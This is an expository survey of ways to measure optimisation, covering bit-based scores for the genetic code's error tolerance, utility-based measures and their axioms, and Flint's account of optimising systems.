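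In *Rare-event sampling analysis uncovers the fitness landscape of the genetic code*, Omachi, Saito and Furusawa (2023) let any codon stand for any amino acid, provided that all 20 appeared and the stop codons stayed in place. This allows about 10⁷⁹ codes. Ten billion ordinary random samples contained none better than the natural code, so they used a sampling method from statistical physics that favours rare low-cost codes and then corrects for that bias. They estimate that one code in 10²⁰ does better, which gives a score of 66.4 bits, compared with the 19.9 bits Freeland and Hurst found using the same cost function.

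| Study | Cost of an error | Alternative codes | Fraction that do better | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haig and Hurst | Polar requirement, all errors equal | Amino acids shuffled among blocks | 2 in 10,000 | 12.3 |
| Freeland and Hurst | The same | The same | 114 in a million | 13.1 |
| Freeland and Hurst | Polar requirement, weighted errors | The same | 1 in a million | 19.9 |
| Gilis and colleagues | Protein stability and amino-acid frequency | The same | 2 in a billion | 28.9 |
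| Gilis and colleagues | The same | Swaps within chemical pathways | 29 in a billion | 25.0 |
| Gilis and colleagues | The same | Swaps between amino acids with equally many codons | 1.3 in a million | 19.6 |
| Omachi and colleagues | Polar requirement, weighted errors | Any amino acid on any codon | 1 in 10²⁰ | 66.4 |

The 46-bit difference between Omachi and colleagues' estimate and Freeland and Hurst's presumably comes mostly from the blocks. In a code without blocks, nearly every misreading of a third base changes the amino acid. Whether the blocks should count in the natural code's favour depends on how they arose. Novozhilov and colleagues argue that they follow from the machinery that reads codons, which checks the first two bases closely and the third only loosely. Omachi and colleagues reply that the blocks can't be fixed, because a few organisms use variant codes in which one or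 several codons have changed meaning. That seems to show only that blocks can change slightly. A cell that reads third bases loosely could hardly have used a code in which every third base mattered, so the 66 bits probably reflect a comparison with many codes that were never possible.

*Optimality in the standard genetic code is robust* (2020) points out that each set of random codes used for comparison implies a hypothesis about how the genetic code evolved. Biologists who disagree about that history will disagree about the code's score, even if they agree on how harmful each error is.

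### Far better than random, but not the best

If only one in a million shuffled codes is better than a given code, there are still about 2.4 trillion better codes. Novozhilov and colleagues searched for better codes with a program that repeatedly swapped amino acids between blocks of codons, always making the swap that lowered the cost most, until no swap lowered it. They ran it on 300 random codes, using polar requirement to calculate the cost. In 81% of cases, the final code had a lower cost than the natural code. In half of all cases, the final cost was also below the lowest the program could reach from the natural code.

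The random codes needed 19 swaps on average to reach a point where no further swap helped, and the natural code needed 9. Novozhilov and colleagues therefore place the natural code about halfway up a peak of moderate height. But the first swaps bring most of the gain, so measured by cost, the natural code has already covered 91% of the distance from the average random code to the top of its own peak.

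In a review the journal printed with the paper, the biologist David Ardell objected that evolution could hardly have made such swaps. Once cells relied on all 20 amino acids, exchanging two of them would have altered almost every protein at once. Novozhilov and colleagues accepted that their model was unrealistic, and they give much the same reason for why the code stopped short of its peak. The search shows that better codes exist, but not that a living cell could have switched to one. If no switch was feasible, the natural code may have been optimal among the options that remained.

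Wnętrzak, Błażej and colleagues (2018), in *The optimality of the standard genetic code*, compared the code with the best and worst codes that an evolutionary algorithm could find on eight objectives. The standard code looked much less optimised in this comparison than it does beside random codes. Such comparisons also depend on the rules for which codes are allowed. *Optimization of the standard genetic code according to three codon positions* (2018) reports that random codes lie about midway between the best and the worst under some rules but much closer to the best under others. Beating the average random code means more under the second kind of rule, because there is less room for improvement.

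The code may also look unfinished because error tolerance was not the only thing that mattered. A code in which every codon stood for the same amino acid would make misreading harmless, but it could not produce useful proteins. About 99% of Omachi and colleagues' highly error-tolerant codes gave only one codon to each of two amino acids with extreme polar requirements, so they had to add a rule that each got at least two. Seo, Tlusty and Jo (2026), in *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand*, scored codes both on how well they limit the effects of errors and on how well their codons match the amounts of each amino acid that organisms use. They found that the natural code is near an optimum over a broad range of settings.

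The second objective has a good independent motive, since cells need amino acids in certain proportions. But it again uses present-day proportions, which the code itself may have helped to set. The natural code also does not excel by every measure. *Robust genetic codes enhance protein evolvability* describes a test of hundreds of thousands of rewired codes using data on six proteins. Codes that tolerate errors well also tend to make it easier for proteins to evolve, but the link is weak, and the natural code is probably not one in a million for evolvability.

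### Selection or a by-product of growth

The results of Haig and Hurst, and later of Freeland and Hurst, led many biologists to conclude that natural selection had favoured codes that limit the damage from errors. A score of 20 bits makes it very unlikely that the code came from a random shuffle, but this isn't evidence against the rival explanations, because they don't involve a random shuffle either.

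Massey (2015), in *Genetic Code Evolution Reveals the Neutral Emergence of Mutational Robustness*, proposes that error tolerance arose as the code grew. Cells match codons to amino acids with adaptor molecules, and enzymes load each adaptor with its amino acid. If a cell duplicates the genes for an adaptor and its enzyme, the copies can drift until they handle a new amino acid. Because the enzyme has changed only a little, the new amino acid will probably resemble the old one. The new amino acid's codons will also be close to the old ones. In Massey's simulations, codes that grew this way could become more error-tolerant than the natural code without being selected for it. This result depends heavily on the assumption that each new amino acid resembles its parent, which the chemistry makes plausible.

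Massey's account changes the baseline from shuffled codes to codes grown by duplication. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of these is at least as error-tolerant as the natural code. The natural code would then score 3.3 bits, which luck could reasonably explain. The 20 bits measured against shuffled codes would still be correct, but would not be evidence of selection for error tolerance.

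Simulations by Omachi and colleagues show that the share of codes of a given kind is a bad guide to how often evolution will produce them, even when selection is certainly at work. Their low-cost codes fall into four groups, the smallest of which contains about 3% of them. When they simulated evolution by selecting for low cost, up to 30% of the runs ended in that group, because selection leads many poor codes to it.

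Another explanation is that the code grew along with the chemical pathways that make amino acids, so that related amino acids inherited related codons. Freeland and Hurst (1998), in *Load minimization of the genetic code*, argue that this history does not explain the pattern. The code scores 25 bits among pathway-restricted codes, which supports their argument, at least on the cost function that Gilis and colleagues used. This score is not evidence against Massey, whose codes grow by a different route.

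A fit between the code and the particular errors that cells make would be better evidence for selection. Freeland and Hurst took 15 random codes that beat the natural code when all errors counted equally. When swaps between bases of the same shape counted at least three times as heavily as other swaps, only one of the 15 still beat it. This is the kind of further success that Yudkowsky asks of a claim about an optimiser, since nobody had used the error pattern to pick out the natural code. The error pattern could instead have adapted to the code, but Freeland and Hurst think this less likely because the bias follows from the shapes of the molecules. The evidence on misreading is weaker. Ardell notes in his review that two of the main sources disagree about the first base.

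The code's failure to reach the best possible arrangement is only weak evidence against selection. In *On Error Minimization in a Sequential Origin of the Standard Genetic Code* (1998), Ardell describes how selection could have worked on separate parts of the code at different times, which would have reduced errors without making the whole code optimal. The code may also have been closer to optimal when it was smaller. In *Exceptional error minimization in putative primordial genetic codes* (2009), Novozhilov and Koonin reconstruct an early code with about ten amino acids. In two of the four versions they tried, no rearrangement of the amino acids reduced the effects of errors any further. Ten amino acids can be arranged in only 3.6 million ways, so a perfect early code of that size would score 21.8 bits, less than the imperfect modern code scores in some of the comparisons above.

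## Measures that count how much better an outcome is

The genetic code scores 28.9 bits against one set of alternative codes and 19.6 bits against another, although it is about equally close to the best code in each set. Several writers have therefore looked for a measure based on utilities, which would reflect how much better an outcome is and not only how rare it is.

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), Matt MacDermott and Alexander Oldenziel consider a system that achieves the second-best of three outcomes. If all three were equally likely, it scores 0.58 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, whether its outcome is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. They think it should score higher in the first case.

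Altair had made a similar complaint in 2012, in *Mathematical measures of optimization power*. Suppose two systems reach outcomes of equal utility, and each had a 1% chance of doing at least that well without optimisation. Both score 6.6 bits. But if the best outcomes the first system missed were only slightly better than the one it reached, while the second missed enormously better ones, the second system's achievement looks much less impressive.

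### Where to put the zero

Altair wanted a measure that is positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted constant optimisation power to make expected utility grow exponentially, because he thought it natural for such systems to improve themselves and get increasing returns. This led him to the proportional growth rate, the rate of change of expected utility divided by the absolute value of expected utility.

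But a growth rate depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. If expected utility rises from 10 to 12, it grows by 20%. Adding 90 to every utility changes none of the system's choices, but expected utility now rises from 100 to 102, an increase of 2%.

Altair noticed this and suggested that utility might have a natural zero at having no resources, since a system without resources can't do anything. But he seems to be confusing what a system can do with how good things are by its own standards. Someone who wants forests to survive may be powerless in a world full of forest, which is still a good outcome by their standards.

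Commenters were unconvinced that utility should have to grow exponentially. One thought it should do so only if optimisation power does too, and would have used the plain rate of change. Another suggested taking the difference between an agent's expected utility and the average utility of all its options, then dividing by the standard deviation of the options' utilities. Shifting or rescaling the utilities leaves that figure unchanged.

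### Utility above the worst outcome

MacDermott and Oldenziel tried measuring every outcome from the worst one. In Yudkowsky's formula, they replaced the share of baseline probability on outcomes at least as good as x with the share of baseline utility that comes from those outcomes, counting only utility above that of the worst outcome, w:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over outcomes y at least as good as x ÷ the same sum over all outcomes ]

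Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the score, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change it either, because the scale factor cancels in the division. Suppose that three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. The best outcome accounts for 4 of the 7 units of utility above the worst, so achieving it scores 0.81 bits. The middle and best outcomes together account for all 7, so achieving the middle one scores zero. The measure therefore fails on the example that motivated it, because the second-best of three outcomes always scores zero, however good it is. This happens because the worst outcome adds nothing to the total.

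MacDermott and Oldenziel instead rejected it because it depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome could never happen. Suppose we add an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a baseline probability of zero. The other three now lie 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004 units above the worst. The best accounts for 1,004 of the 3,007 units and scores 1.58 bits, and the middle one scores 0.58 bits.

Their claim that an impossible disaster can make the score arbitrarily low is wrong. They reason that nearly all the baseline utility then comes from avoiding something that was never going to happen. But when calculated, the scores rise towards Yudkowsky's, because three outcomes that are all about 1,000 units above the worst count almost equally. The measure is still unsatisfactory, because it was introduced to take utilities into account and an imaginary outcome can cancel their effect.

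One reader proposed measuring from the default instead of the worst outcome. But if the default is the baseline's average, utilities above and below it cancel out, so the formula divides by zero.

### Six requirements and what follows from them

In a second essay three months later, MacDermott and Oldenziel listed the properties that a good measure should have. They hoped to do for optimisation what Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had done for information. Their measure scores a change from one probability distribution to another. Let p be the baseline, q the distribution with the system at work, and E_q[u] the expected utility under q. The score OP(p, q, u) should meet six conditions:

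- **Continuity:** small changes in p, q or u make only small changes in the score.
- **Scaling:** OP(p, q, au) = OP(p, q, u) for any a > 0.
- **Shifting:** OP(p, q, u + b) = OP(p, q, u) for any b.
- **Zero:** OP(p, q, u) = 0 whenever E_q[u] = E_p[u].
- **Monotonicity:** OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u) whenever E_q[u] > E_r[u].
- **Mixing:** OP(p, λq + (1 − λ)r, u) = λOP(p, q, u) + (1 − λ)OP(p, r, u) for any λ from 0 to 1.

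The mixing condition means that if a coin toss decides which of two systems runs, the combined system's score is the average of their scores, weighted by the coin's probabilities. A measure meets this condition if and only if its score for a distribution is an average of scores for single outcomes, just as entropy is an average of surprisals.

They also informally required the measure to be "interesting and not weird". A measure is weird if an impossible outcome can change its value. An interesting measure leads to insights that would be hard to reach by thinking about utilities directly, so it can't merely restate expected utility.

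They then proved that every measure meeting the six formal conditions has the same basic form, which can be written as:

OP(p, q, u) = (E_q[u] − E_p[u]) ÷ s

Here s is a positive number that sets the unit. It may depend on the baseline and the utility function, but not on what the system achieves. The score is therefore the gain in expected utility, measured in that unit.

The proof uses the mixing condition to write the score as an average of numbers f(x), one for each outcome. The scaling and shifting conditions make f the same for every equivalent version of the utility function u. Since f gives each outcome a number, it is itself a utility function, and monotonicity makes it rank all gambles in the same order as u. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two utility functions that rank all gambles alike differ only by a positive scale and a shift. The zero condition determines the shift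 by requiring the baseline to score zero.

The theorem has to exclude utility functions that rate all outcomes equally, because the score can't be continuous there. The scaling condition keeps the score constant as we shrink u towards zero, but when u is zero, every distribution has the same expected utility and the score has to be 0.

### How much the result rules out

MacDermott and Oldenziel call this "moderately strong evidence" that no interesting measure can meet the six conditions. They accept that a clever choice of s might prove them wrong. Their own example, which they find uninteresting, sets s to the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes.

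A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested two measures of this form. One is the share of the possible gain that was achieved, which sets s to the highest utility minus the baseline's expected utility. Novozhilov and colleagues' figure of 91% for the genetic code is a share of this kind. But adding an impossible outcome that is much better than the rest raises the highest utility, so every gain becomes a smaller share.

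The other sets s to the standard deviation of utility under the baseline. In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, the baseline has a mean of 2.33 and a standard deviation of 1.70, so getting the middle outcome for certain scores 0.39. Impossible outcomes don't affect this score. The measure meets the six conditions as long as outcomes of different utility can occur under the baseline, and it isn't weird in the way that ruled out the earlier proposal.

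It is less clear whether such a measure is interesting. With a fixed baseline and utility function, any measure of this form ranks systems exactly as expected utility does. It can add something only when we compare achievements on different problems, and some readers doubted that such comparisons make sense. One asked whether two identical agents should get the same score if one is given an easy task and the other an impossible one. Another participant thought the agent with the easy task probably does have more optimisation power, and that an unfair comparison is no reason to give up on a measure.

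Standard deviations also lack one of the main advantages of bits, which is that bits gained on unrelated tasks can be added together. If a system gains one standard deviation on each of two unrelated tasks that vary equally, its combined score rises by only 1.41 standard deviations of the combined score.

MacDermott and Oldenziel thought the best next step was to add a condition on sequences of changes. For example, the score for going from p to r might have to equal the score from p to q plus the score from q to r. With the formula above, this holds only if the unit s is the same for every baseline. But then s can't exclude impossible outcomes, because only the baseline shows which outcomes are impossible. The standard deviation passes the test of weirdness because it depends on the baseline, and it fails this condition for the same reason.

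One could instead reject some of the conditions. A reader who wanted to maximise his income questioned monotonicity, which implies that robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it takes less optimisation power than getting a menial job that pays more. One answer was that we may only want to credit useful optimisation, but the objection still seems reasonable if the aim is to measure how hard something is to achieve.

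### Bits against expected utility

To apply the conditions to Yudkowsky's measure, MacDermott and Oldenziel averaged its score over the outcomes a system might produce. The averaged score meets the scaling, shifting and mixing conditions but fails the others.

Their counterexample to monotonicity uses the three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4. A system that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. A system that tosses a fair coin between the worst and the best has an expected utility of 2. It scores 0 bits when it gets the worst and 1.58 when it gets the best, so it averages 0.79 bits, which is more than the first system scores despite the lower expected utility.

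The result is stranger when compared with the baseline of leaving everything to chance, which has an expected utility of 2.33 and averages 0.72 bits. Measured in bits, the gamble ranks first, the baseline second, and getting the middle outcome for certain last. The ranking by expected utility is the reverse.

Continuity fails because of ties. If the worst outcome improves from 0 towards 3, the middle outcome stays at 0.58 bits until the two are equal, then drops to zero because every outcome is now at least as good as the middle one.

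This problem is less serious for Yudkowsky than it looks, because he defined the score for a single outcome, and MacDermott and Oldenziel added the averaging. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he ranked uncertain plans by their expected utility instead of their average score.

A commenter suggested another way around the problem: calculate the baseline probability of getting at least the expected utility that the system achieves. If baseline utilities follow a bell curve, raising expected utility by one standard deviation scores about 2.7 bits. Another reader objected that this was Yudkowsky's measure, and the commenter agreed. He may have conceded too quickly, because the two measures agree when the outcome is certain but not for gambles. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the coin toss between the worst and best outcomes has an expected utility of 2. The baseline does at least that well with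 probability two thirds, so the gamble scores 0.58 bits. If the middle outcome is worth only 1, that probability falls to one third and the gamble scores 1.58 bits. The outcomes are ranked the same way in both cases, so the difference in score comes from the utilities.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, another LessWrong writer, proposed a measure that gives up the mixing condition and keeps the other five. It is based on how far a system moves the world from its baseline, whether for better or worse, which he calls disturbance. The optimisation is then the least disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility:

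OP(p, q, u) = the smallest KL(p‖r) among distributions r with E_r[u] ≥ E_q[u]

KL(p‖r) is the KL divergence of the baseline p from r. If the system lowers expected utility, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would return expected utility to its baseline level.

In the three-outcome example, the system that always gets the middle outcome changes the probabilities much more than is needed to raise expected utility to 3. Moving one sixth of the probability from the worst outcome to the best would have the same effect, so the system scores only the divergence for that smaller change, 0.14 bits. The gamble between worst and best does worse than the baseline and scores −0.02 bits, so the measure now ranks the two systems correctly.

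With only two outcomes there is no wasted motion, because the chance of the better one determines the whole distribution. Suppose a coin is fair under the baseline and heads is better. The table gives Garrabrant's score and the score from swapping p and r in the divergence.

| Chance of heads with the system | Garrabrant's score, from KL(p‖r) | Score from KL(r‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.21 bits | 0.19 bits |
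| 90% | 0.74 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 2.33 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 100% | infinite | 1 bit |

Garrabrant's score becomes infinite when heads is certain, because tails has a probability of one half under the baseline and zero under the system. Someone who puts the coin down heads up therefore counts as having done an infinite amount of optimisation. Yudkowsky's measure gives 1 bit, which seems much more sensible.

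MacDermott and Oldenziel thought that this measure was "not obviously weird", but adding an impossible outcome can distort it too. If heads is worth 1 and tails 0, a system that gets heads 90% of the time scores 0.74 bits against a baseline of a fair coin. Adding an outcome worth a million that never occurs under the baseline reduces this score to almost nothing, because a distribution can now match the system's expected utility by keeping the coin fair and giving the new outcome a chance of about one in 2.5 million. That distribution's divergence from the baseline is less than a millionth of a bit.

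Swapping p and r fixes both problems. Certainty of the best outcome then gets the same score as on Yudkowsky's measure. Any distribution that gives some probability to an outcome that is impossible under the baseline has infinite divergence, so it can't serve as a low-divergence alternative. The score is then infinite only if expected utility exceeds that of every outcome the baseline allows. All such systems tie at infinity, so this variant loses some strict monotonicity, but that seems a minor drawback.

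### Utilities as description lengths

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) connects utility and bits through codes. An efficient code uses short strings for common things, as Morse code uses a single dot for "e" but four symbols for "q". If a model gives outcome x the probability m(x), the best code for that model describes x in log₂(1/m(x)) bits. Wentworth treats optimisation as changing the world so that a fixed code can describe it more briefly. For example, a code designed for a world that probably contains a house describes a finished house in fewer bits than a pile of timber.

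Setting m(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u over all outcomes, turns any utility function u on a finite set of outcomes into such a model. The description of x then takes log₂ Z − u(x) bits. Since log₂ Z is constant, each extra unit of expected utility shortens the average description by one bit, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the average description length.

For utilities of 0, 3 and 4, Z is 1 + 8 + 16 = 25, and the descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. Getting the middle outcome for certain takes 1.64 bits, while an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes takes 2.64 bits on average. The gamble takes one bit more, which matches its expected utility being one lower, at 2 rather than 3.

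The average description length also equals the entropy of the outcome distribution plus that distribution's KL divergence from the model. Here both systems have a divergence of 1.64 bits, and the gamble's extra bit is entropy. If nothing can change the entropy, maximising utility means making the world resemble the model as closely as possible. If the entropy can change, it doesn't mean that, because the best policy in the example gets the top outcome every time, while the model gives that outcome a probability of only 64%. Wentworth replies that one can always hold the entropy fixed by enlarging the description of the world. If the choice is between tossing a coin and rolling a die, the larger description includes both the toss and the roll every time, and the choice determines only which result counts.

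A commenter asked how this could work for someone who always prefers more paperclips, since utility would have no upper limit but a description can't be shorter than zero bits. Wentworth replied that Z and the length of every description become infinite, but one can still calculate the difference in bits between two descriptions.

None of this provides a natural unit of optimisation. If we multiply the utilities by 10, the middle outcome's advantage over the gamble becomes 10 bits, although every choice stays the same. Wentworth points out that each utility function has a different model for each scale, and MacDermott and Oldenziel conclude that his bits are just renamed units of utility.

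One reader of *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ states, a random quarter of them bad and the rest good. Narrowing the world down to the good states shortens the description only from 100 bits to 99.58, however much better those states are. In Wentworth's code, a good state's description is shorter than a random state's by, on average, a quarter of the utility gap between good and bad. The saving is therefore 0.25 bits if the gap is 1 and 25 bits if the gap is 100.

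The scale of a utility function might have a meaning if a system chooses at random, with odds that rise exponentially with utility. A larger scale would then make its choices more consistent. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised this possibility, and someone replied by asking where the scale would come from.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott and other colleagues, later gave a way to obtain it from behaviour. For each level of expected utility, they construct the most random policy that achieves it. They score a system by how accurately the best-fitting of these policies predicts its actions. Rescaling or shifting the utilities doesn't change the score, because it only relabels the levels. The score is lowest for a system that acts at random and highest for one that always takes a uniquely best action. A system can't count as directed at a utility function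 whose value it can't affect. This measure is closer to Yudkowsky's test of whether a goal helps to predict behaviour than to a measure of how much better things turned out.

### Orderings for optimisation, utilities for agents

By 2023 Altair had stopped looking for a measure based on utilities. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* he argued that optimisation only requires a system's state to move up an ordering. Agents do need utilities, because they choose between actions with uncertain results.

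Altair illustrates this with five states, ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best. An agent in state C can choose a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, or a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't determine which gamble is better. If the states are evenly spaced in value, the two gambles have the same expected value, and a slight increase in the value of E makes the second one better. Altair thinks that natural selection never faces such a choice, because it produces random mutations and some of them die out. Gradient descent, which Flint's program used to find the square root of two, just moves in whichever direction reduces the number being minimised. Altair admits that someone might still be able to describe these processes as calculating expected utility.

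MacDermott wondered whether weights could make sense without an agent. If a ball rolling down a hill ends up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one, those frequencies might serve as something like a utility function. But he noted that it would be circular to work out the utilities from what the ball usually does and then use them to measure how well it did. Altair replied that he had never needed weights and worked only with deterministic systems, which follow a single course from any given start.

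This view avoids the impossibility result because it gives up the conditions about expected utility. Yudkowsky still uses an ordering, as in LessWrong's overview page *Optimization*, which he edited in May 2026.

However, an ordering can't show how strongly something is optimised. *Order-theoretic optimization* acknowledges that comparing the strength of two processes usually requires a probability measure or even a utility function. When outcomes depend on chance, an ordering may not even show whether there has been an improvement. It does show one if the system makes the outcome at least as likely as before to reach each level of the ranking, and more likely to reach some level. Expected utility is then higher under every utility function that fits the ranking. But if a system makes both the best and the worst outcomes more common, as the gamble in the three-outcome example does, whether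 it has improved anything depends on how much better the best outcome is than the others.

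## Optimisation as reaching a target despite disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends towards a small set of target states from many starting states, even when disturbed. This definition depends on how the system behaves when something interferes with it along the way, whereas measures based on bits or utilities score an outcome after it has happened.

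### The parts of the definition

Flint imagines sealing his team of house-builders in a chamber with food, beds, lighting, building materials, a blueprint and good reasons to follow it. He treats the whole chamber as the system, including the builders, because the materials wouldn't become a house without them and because he wants to study the system without first deciding which part of it does the optimising.

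The basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which a system moves to its target. For the chamber, it contains every arrangement of healthy builders and usable materials. The target set is much smaller and contains only the arrangements in which a house matches the blueprint. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the system is still in the basin, and the builders put the wall back the next day. Scrambling all the atoms in the chamber would push the system out of the basin, because no builders would be left to build the house.

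Mathematicians who study dynamical systems, whose states change over time by fixed rules, call such a target an attractor. Flint acknowledges that his idea is very close to theirs. One reader argued that the condition about disturbance is therefore redundant, because a disturbance that leaves a system inside its basin only gives it a new starting state, from which it moves to the target by definition. This is right for a single disturbance, but repeated disturbances could keep a system from ever reaching the target. In practice, the condition means that the basin has to be wide in the directions in which disturbances are likely to push the system.

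### Overwriting the square root

At each step, Flint's square-root program updates its estimate x by subtracting a thousandth of 4x(x² − 2), the slope of (x² − 2)². It stops when the slope is within 0.00000001 of zero, which takes about 1,300 steps from a first guess of 1.

Suppose someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running. The slope there is 4 × 3 × 7 = 84, so the next estimate is 3 − 0.084, or 2.916, and the estimates keep falling towards 1.41421. The program takes longer but reaches the same answer. Flint points out that few programs recover like this. Overwriting an important variable in a web server would probably crash it or make it produce the wrong page.

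The basin is smaller than Flint says it is. Flint includes every number the computer can store, but the program reliably finds 1.41421 only from positive numbers up to about 15.8. If someone changes the estimate to −1, the program converges on −1.41421, which minimises the function equally well but is not the intended answer. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops immediately and returns 0. At 23 the correction is so large that the next estimate is −25.5, followed by 40.5 and −225, each further from the answer than the last.

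He also claims that if the program has time to converge fully, the interference doesn't change even the last bit of the final answer. After a reader questioned this, he conceded that most numerical algorithms are not quite so stable. With the stopping rule above, an estimate that approaches from 3 can differ from one that approaches from 1 at about the ninth decimal place. The program is still an optimising system, but only for some starting points and to a certain precision.

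### From a ball in a valley to the universe

A ball in a valley is Flint's simplest physical case. The basin contains every position in the valley, and the target is the bottom, or any of several low points if the valley is uneven. The ball will still end up at a low point if someone moves it or pushes it as it rolls. Flint therefore counts the ball and valley as an optimising system, but a weak one, because few other kinds of disturbance leave the result unchanged. For example, the ball stops rolling if someone reshapes it into a cube.

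Adding a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom makes the system stronger. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball alone will stop there, but the robot can lift it over. Flint considers the difference between the two systems to be one of degree.

A growing tree also qualifies as an optimising system. Flint considers a region 100 metres across in each direction, containing soil, air and one tree. The basin contains every state with a living tree, including those where the tree is still a seed in the ground, and the target set contains the states in which the tree has reached its full size. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape, but the tree still grows to full size. Even a tree cut down at the base may sprout a new trunk.

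Flint doesn't count a billiard table with the balls in motion as an optimising system, but this is correct only if a state consists of the balls' positions alone. If someone moves one ball by a few centimetres, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement, so the table doesn't tend towards any particular arrangement. If a state also includes the balls' speeds, the states in which nothing moves are a tiny share of the total, and the table returns to them after every nudge.

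He also excludes a satellite, because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back. Later in the essay he uses a satellite to illustrate a limit cycle, a repeating loop that a system settles into. This seems to be a slip, because an undisturbed satellite doesn't settle into a loop. One reader noted that whether a satellite qualifies also depends on what counts as part of the system. Thin air slows a satellite in low orbit, so over a long enough period it tends to end up as wreckage on the ground. A satellite with thrusters that correct its course tends towards its chosen orbit, and the air is then a disturbance.

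Flint concludes that the universe as a whole is at most an extremely weak optimising system. It tends towards maximum disorder, with matter and energy spread almost evenly through space. But nearly all possible arrangements of its particles are already close to maximum disorder, so the target set is almost as large as the basin. A reader drew the opposite conclusion, that a system which gets nearly everything into its target must be a strong one. Flint's answer seems better, because a randomly chosen state would almost certainly be in the target anyway.

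### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint describes optimising systems along three dimensions. One is robustness, which is how many ways, and how severely, one can disturb a system without stopping it from reaching its target. A self-driving car can still reach its destination if someone moves it to another street, but probably not if someone alters the essential code in its computer's memory.

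A system can gain robustness in one respect and lose it in another. The robot in the valley can cope with barriers, but changing a single bit of its memory might disable it, whereas hardly any microscopic change would stop a ball from rolling. A reader objected that this makes overall robustness hard to measure, because flicking an off switch is a tiny physical change with an enormous effect. To count it as a large disturbance, we would already have to know which part of the system does the optimising, and Flint's definition was supposed to make that unnecessary.

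Duality is the extent to which a system divides into an engine that does the optimising and an object that it optimises. A tree is harder to divide this way than a robot moving a vase. The tree's DNA is a poor candidate for the engine, because every cell has a copy and a strand of DNA can do nothing without the cell around it. Natural selection isn't the engine either, because it shaped the tree's ancestors and plays no part in how this one grows. Flint therefore thinks that the question of which part is the optimiser often has no answer, just as nobody can say whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

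Flint suggests that systems with a clear engine tend to be robust to changes in the object but fragile to changes in the engine. This is only a rough guide. One reader pointed out that a well-designed control system is an engine but would keep working if one of its servers failed. Flint agreed that the duality between engine and object is a poor test of whether a system contains something like an artificial intelligence.

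Another reader suggested a way to identify something like an engine without dividing up the system. Under this proposal, an object performs a task if adding it to its surroundings turns the whole into an optimising system for that task's target. A robot therefore performs the task of moving the vase. But accounting software also performs the task of getting the books right, since adding it to an office with an accountant creates an optimising system for that target, and the reader accepted that the test was too broad.

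Retargetability is how easily a very small change can give a system a different target while leaving it equally robust. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase to another room. To make a ball roll to a different place, one has to reshape the valley. The tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require the same change to the DNA in all its cells. According to one reader, one usually has to make such changes before a system decides what to do. Someone who wants a warmer house can turn up the thermostat or make its sensor read too low, but altering the boiler is more likely to break the heating than to give it a new target.

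### Tendencies and improbable outcomes

On Yudkowsky's measure, the driver who shuffled his parcels and happened to get the shortest round would score 5.9 bits, because a round that short was improbable. He isn't part of an optimising system in Flint's sense, because if someone had reordered the parcels before he left, nothing would have restored the shortest round. The ball in the valley is an optimising system in Flint's sense, but if the baseline includes the valley, it scores close to zero because it was almost certain to reach the bottom.

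One can still express Flint's idea in bits by comparing the sizes of the basin and the target. If a basin has 1,024 equally likely states and the target is one of them, the system narrows the possibilities by 10 bits. But a reader showed that this figure is easy to inflate. If a programmer adds ten on-off switches that the program turns off at every step, the basin becomes 1,024 times larger while the target stays the same size. The score doubles to 20 bits, although the program does nothing more useful. Armstrong's wider printer had the same effect on Yudkowsky's measure.

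The two accounts also disagree about calculations that don't repeat a step. Instead of improving an estimate, a program could find where the slope 4x(x² − 2) equals zero, which gives 0 and ±1.41421, and return the positive solution, which minimises the function. On Yudkowsky's measure this program does as well as Flint's, since it gives the same answer. But Flint's account excludes it, because it has no running estimate to correct, and overwriting a number halfway through would make the answer wrong. The reader who raised this case saw no reason to deny that it was optimisation. That objection seems fair, and it suggests that Flint has defined one way of optimising rather than optimisation in general.

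### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers and engineers had worked for decades on a similar idea called goal-directedness. One of the founding papers is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

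Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, even though someone designed it for a purpose, because its hands are not moving towards a final position. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague. They define teleological behaviour more precisely, as behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal determines the correction.

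Feedback can also carry a system away from its goal. If a machine that follows a moving light turns too far, it gets a stronger signal to turn back, and may then turn too far the other way. The swings get wider until it misses the light. The same thing happens to the square-root program when it starts from 23. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare the machine to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, whose hands shake more and more as they lift a glass of water to their lips.

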